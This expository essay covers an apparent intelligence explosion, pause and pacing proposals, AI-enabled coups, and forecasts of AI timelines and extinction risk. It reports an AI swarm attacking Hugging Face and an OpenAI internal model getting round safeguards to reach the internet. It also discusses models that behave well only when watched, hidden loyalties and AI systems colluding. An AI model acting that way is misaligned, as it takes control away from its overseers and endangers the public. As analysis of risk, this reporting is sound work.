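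Amodei thinks a more capable, similarly misaligned swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last. A more capable swarm could hide its preparations better or succeed in its attack.

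The damage was small and the company now knows about the problem, so an optimist can fairly call this learning from mistakes if the developers find the cause. If they only train away the visible behaviour, they may teach the next model to hide it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, search their training data and retrain models without parts of it. Such experiments could identify the cause, but they take time.

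OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got round safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. These decisions show that a company can find a problem and accept a setback to deal with it. However, cancelling a release protects the public less than it appears to, because the model still exists inside the company, and the July attack came from a test rather than a product.

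### What a fast takeoff changes

How quickly capability rises affects the outcome in three main ways. The most obvious is that a faster rise leaves people less time to correct mistakes. Suppose developers need three months to find the cause of a flaw and fix it. If a new generation of AI arrives every year, they can finish before the next one. If one arrives every two weeks, about six more will appear in the meantime, and all of them may inherit the flaw.

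Automated alignment research would speed up the repairs, but perhaps by less than AI speeds up other work. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked alone for days, and developers might need many such runs to detect them reliably. Capability tests often produce results much sooner. If so, alignment would keep improving during an explosion but still fall behind capabilities.

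A fast takeoff also leaves fewer systems of similar strength. If software becomes twice as efficient every year, a company six months ahead of its rivals has software about 1.4 times as efficient as theirs. If efficiency doubles every month, the same lead makes its software 64 times as efficient. In a slow takeoff, other companies' systems could help contain one that went wrong. But a slow takeoff also gives more people access to dangerous systems, and the systems might cooperate with one another instead of with their owners.

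The third effect is on who holds power. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI favours few additional rules for AI at around its present level, which it sees as normal technology, and treats superintelligence as a separate case. But if progress is fast enough, today's AI could develop into superintelligence before governments have written rules for it, and whichever company or government was ahead would then make the most important decisions.

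### Aligned to whom?

An explosion could therefore have a third outcome, in which a few people use obedient AI to rule everyone else. Solving the technical problem of alignment would not prevent this and might make it easier. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A ruler whose AI systems could do all of those jobs would need almost nobody's cooperation.

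Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry about AI systems loyal to one leader, loyalties developers have hidden in a system, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful abilities. Amodei raised a related concern in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he imagined millions of AI systems as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz summarises his worry as power growing faster than institutions do.

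Defences against a takeover by AI can conflict with defences against a takeover by people. Keeping advanced AI in a few secure buildings makes it easier to watch, but gives more power to whoever controls them. Altman's plan to spread superintelligence widely would reduce that power, but give more people the means to do harm. Developers could also train AI to refuse illegal orders, including those from the head of the company. But a system that can refuse its owners is harder to correct if it has misunderstood the law or acquired the wrong goals.

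Outside inspectors who could examine a model's training might find hidden loyalties as well as accidental flaws, and their access would make it harder for a leader to seize power in secret. Inspection would do little against a government that controlled the inspectors.

### Slowing down on purpose

People could also avoid both scenarios by choosing to prevent an explosion or slow it down. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories did not stop. A statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

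By 2026 some of the people building the systems were also asking for restraint. An open letter in July called for "pacing the frontier", and in early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "extreme caution" was needed. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later. His two reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and his belief that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thinks the 2023 letter made little sense at the time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Now that models can deceive and act by themselves, he believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk with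 an extra year or two. He would let training continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm it.

He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among democratic countries and their AI companies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman and Musk both said he was right, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. A voluntary White House accord later that month recommended similar steps. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

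On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would start training its next major model in January instead of November. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller experiments continued, but the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants US law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

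A fixed wait between generations could limit an explosion in a way that a single delay can't. If each new model takes 60 days of work, adding 14 days lengthens the cycle by at most 23%. But if AI reduced the work to a single day, the cycle would still take 15 days, or 91 with the longer wait. An explosion needs doublings that keep getting shorter, and a minimum time between generations rules that out, provided the gain per generation doesn't keep growing. The rule would be weaker in practice, because companies could keep doing research with the previous model during the wait. Anthropic also exempts safety research, and a method that makes AI more reliable may also make it more capable.

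Another approach is to make progress depend on evidence of safety instead of a fixed waiting period. Amodei suggests checkpoints at which a model that reaches a certain capability must meet specific safety conditions before it can advance, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed something similar on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, with limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and new safeguards at each threshold. Checkpoints would avoid pointless delays, but unlike a waiting period, they depend on tests that can distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only when someone is watching.

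### Who would check, and who would join

Voluntary restraint is hard for outsiders to verify. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November announcement. The article accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus would be a legal risk, but objects that the company alone decides when the delay has achieved its purpose.

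Embedded evaluators are supposed to answer this objection. However, the blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that companies have let evaluators in but not shown them everything an employee could see, to protect trade secrets. It adds that companies could publish the risk reports a law requires while evading the law's purpose, unless somebody has the power to reject a bad report. Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are not enough and wants the measures required by law.

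Competition makes it hard for AI companies to keep promises to pause. Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. Companies may need governments' permission to agree on such standards, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

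The same problem exists between countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that the argument about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that China doesn't join, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everybody. It also notes that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. After the change of February 2026, his promise to stop is not very reassuring.

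An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but from the outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a plan that more than two dozen researchers proposed in October. During a pause of perhaps ten years, manufacturers would make only chips that can run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones. Governments would have to watch a few chip companies instead of every programmer. With nobody making training chips, there would also be less risk of a stockpile causing a sudden jump when the pause ended, which critics of pauses often warn about.

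The chips already in data centres would be harder to control, and better software could make them more useful. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, after ten years a company could train the same model with about 1/59,000 of the computing power. A pause would slow these improvements, because researchers need to train models to find out which ideas work, but it would not stop them. Controls on chips could probably prevent a fast explosion for years, but they would need to become stricter over time. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to any limit on training.

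### What a delay would cost

Delay would also mean more deaths if the hopeful scenario is right. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die every year, and a superintelligence that could prevent all of those deaths would save that many people for each year it arrived sooner.

Even on this very generous assumption, a small reduction in risk would justify waiting. Sixty million is about 0.75% of the people now alive. If a year's delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would save more of them on average than would die because of it, without counting future generations. At Carlsmith's first estimate of 5% total risk, the year would have to remove about a seventh of the risk. For someone who thinks the risk is below 0.75%, this argument does not justify the delay.

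The calculation assumes that researchers would use the year well and the delay wouldn't give the lead to a more reckless developer. It also leaves out the danger of a small group taking power. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead. That would make an accident less likely but leave the same few companies ahead.

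## What forecasters expect and how past predictions fared

The value of a year's delay depends on how soon superintelligence could arrive and how likely it is to go wrong. Nobody can measure either, so several groups have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters for estimates.

### What AI researchers think

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023.

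Some respondents read a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion: once AI systems do nearly all research, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent put the chance that this was broadly correct at 41–60%, as in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full spread for 2016, when only 21% of respondents chose that range. Half gave the argument a chance of 40% or less, and 29% gave it more than 60%.

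AI Impacts also asked what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years. So the typical researcher took the argument seriously but did not expect progress as fast as *AI 2027* describes.

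Many respondents gave some weight to both extremes. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates in the table are the years by which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do the work, assuming science continues without major disruption.

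| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Yet in 2024 the date for occupations was 56 years later than the date for tasks. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Different people answered the two questions, but that would not normally produce a gap that large. The wording evidently affects the answers more than several years of AI progress do.

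AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year. It combines researchers' answers to two questions from the 2023 survey into a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The best-known result is the median estimate of the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, just enough to put the median there. In 2023, the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording.

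When researchers rated their concern about scenarios over the next thirty years, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, but only 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. About a third wanted global AI progress to be faster, about a third wanted it to be slower, and most of the rest preferred the current speed.

AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people to the 2024 survey, and about 10% responded. People who are worried or excited about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. In the 2023 survey, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but this check can't detect whether respondents and non-respondents within each group had different opinions. Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event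 on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same extinction question before the event began.

The survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its respondents from. This matters because company researchers and academics seem to disagree about an intelligence explosion. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical about explosive growth. Company staff know more about the newest systems, but they also have a stronger motive to believe their work will change the world.

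### Forecasts that differ by decades

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

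The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. This assumption makes the dates earlier because it excludes the chance that AGI does not arrive this century, which the median expert put at 20%. Someone who held all the median expert's views would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2057.

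The experts also gave AI an 11% chance of mattering as much as the rise of humans by 2040. Such an impact would not require an intelligence explosion, but 11% is high for people whose median date for AGI is a decade later.

The website Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who wants to contribute. In late July 2026, it listed a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system. To count, a system must pass a two-hour conversation test with judges trying to expose it and assemble a complicated model car, which requires good control of a robot. The forecast for a "weakly general" system, which doesn't need a robot, was August 2028.

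The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress than the Institute's experts, but its predicted dates have moved both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That December, the *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The table shows how two of the forecasters have since changed their median dates for an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it.

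| Forecast from | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April dates come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which attributes the change mainly to faster progress by AI coding agents. In August, the forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Even with that assumption, Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

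By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected an AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* bases this forecast mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The group interprets this as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Three months earlier, its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

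The forecasters were right to take such a surprise seriously, but the surprise also suggests that their model was wrong, and they could not establish why. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times, and several of the new methods for predicting the date depend on METR's estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks progress could be very fast but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

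These forecasts don't contradict one another as much as their dates suggest. The same person could expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, robots to catch up by 2032, and most of an expert panel to agree much later that AI beats professionals in every office job. That person could also have answered differently in December 2024, before two years of rapid progress. But different definitions can't explain the whole gap. If an AI that replaces researchers in 2027 started an explosion, the Institute's AGI should follow within a few years, not in 2050. Most of the Institute's experts must therefore expect a later start, a slower process or both.

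### Why worried and unworried experts disagree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and experts debated threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

The Institute then tried a more intensive method with fewer people, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger. The worried participants were all experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The Institute chose them because they disagreed, so their estimates do not represent experts or forecasters in general. The participants read each other's arguments, discussed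 them and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds.

At the start, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 25% among the worried participants and 0.1% among the sceptics. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, so the worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

The Institute measured how much a crux mattered by how much each person expected the answer to change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. It asked them how likely a "yes" was, and how likely catastrophe would be after a "yes" and after a "no". Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 20% chance and thinks there is a 25% chance that a warning sign will appear by 2030. If the sign would double their estimate to 40%, they should lower it to about 13% if no sign appears.

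One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find evidence before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the twenty-point gap between the two camps by only about one percentage point. This suggests that their main disagreement was not about the next few years. Both camps also expected very capable AI, giving about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100.

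Most of the disagreement was about what would happen later. The sceptics expected AI to take longer to surpass people at everything, thought it less likely to develop goals that could lead to extinction, and thought killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI. They were also more confident that society would respond to the danger.

These views reflected a disagreement about what counts as evidence. The sceptics thought a claim so far outside past experience needs strong proof, whereas the worried group thought past experience offers little evidence about creating something more intelligent than people. More facts about AI may do little to settle that disagreement.

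The two groups were much closer over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40% for a broader set of disasters over that period, including a major fall in population or a very low quality of life. Much of the original gap therefore came from how soon the outcome had to happen and how severe it had to be.

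With only 22 participants, the study can't establish how common these reasons are. It also took place weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and some participants may have changed their minds since. It is still the best direct evidence of why the camps disagree, because it tested whether poor communication was the cause and found that it mostly wasn't.

### Dates that have come and gone

Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, though he also gave a looser range of 2005 to 2030, which has not ended yet.

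Müller and Bostrom noted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. The Institute's expert median of 2050, which was 24 years away, fits this pattern suspiciously well. But in AI Impacts' surveys, the date for machines that can do every task went from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in 2024, so researchers were not just repeating a fixed number of years.

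Kurzweil's predictions that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity will arrive in 2045 can't be scored yet. The first is now close to many other forecasts, although it was much earlier than most researchers' estimates when he made it. Of 147 predictions he made for 2009, Kurzweil rated 86% as correct or essentially correct, but volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong rated fewer than half of the 2009 predictions in one of Kurzweil's books as true. Many of the predictions were vague enough that Kurzweil and the volunteers could both have rated them honestly.

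More recent forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had reached this standard.

The Institute's panel made a similar mistake in spring 2026. When the survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took people about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

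*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd himself also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd found that developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Their record is better than their commercial interests would suggest, but it covers one unusually fast period. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate in such a period without being better at predicting when it will end.

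### How far to trust forecasts without a precedent

Weather forecasters learn from thousands of past forecasts, but nobody has seen an intelligence explosion or human extinction. If someone gives extinction a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, their estimate could still have been right. Forecasters can test their judgement on benchmarks and company revenues, but predicting whether a superintelligence would care about people takes different skills. When the Institute scored the early questions from its 2022 tournament, it found no clear link between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks therefore does not show that their low estimates of extinction risk are wrong.

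Forecasts for the next year or two deserve some weight, especially when they concern a regularly measured trend. Forecasts of when AI will automate research deserve less, because careful forecasters have moved their dates by years within months. Nobody's record justifies near-certainty that automation will come in 2027 or that it is decades away.

Of these forecasts, the probabilities of extinction deserve the least trust as exact figures. A respondent who answers 10% may mean little more than that the danger is plausible, and small changes to the question can change the answer. But informed people's estimates range from about 0.1% to more than 90%, so anyone who treats the risk as zero needs a strong argument that most of them have missed.
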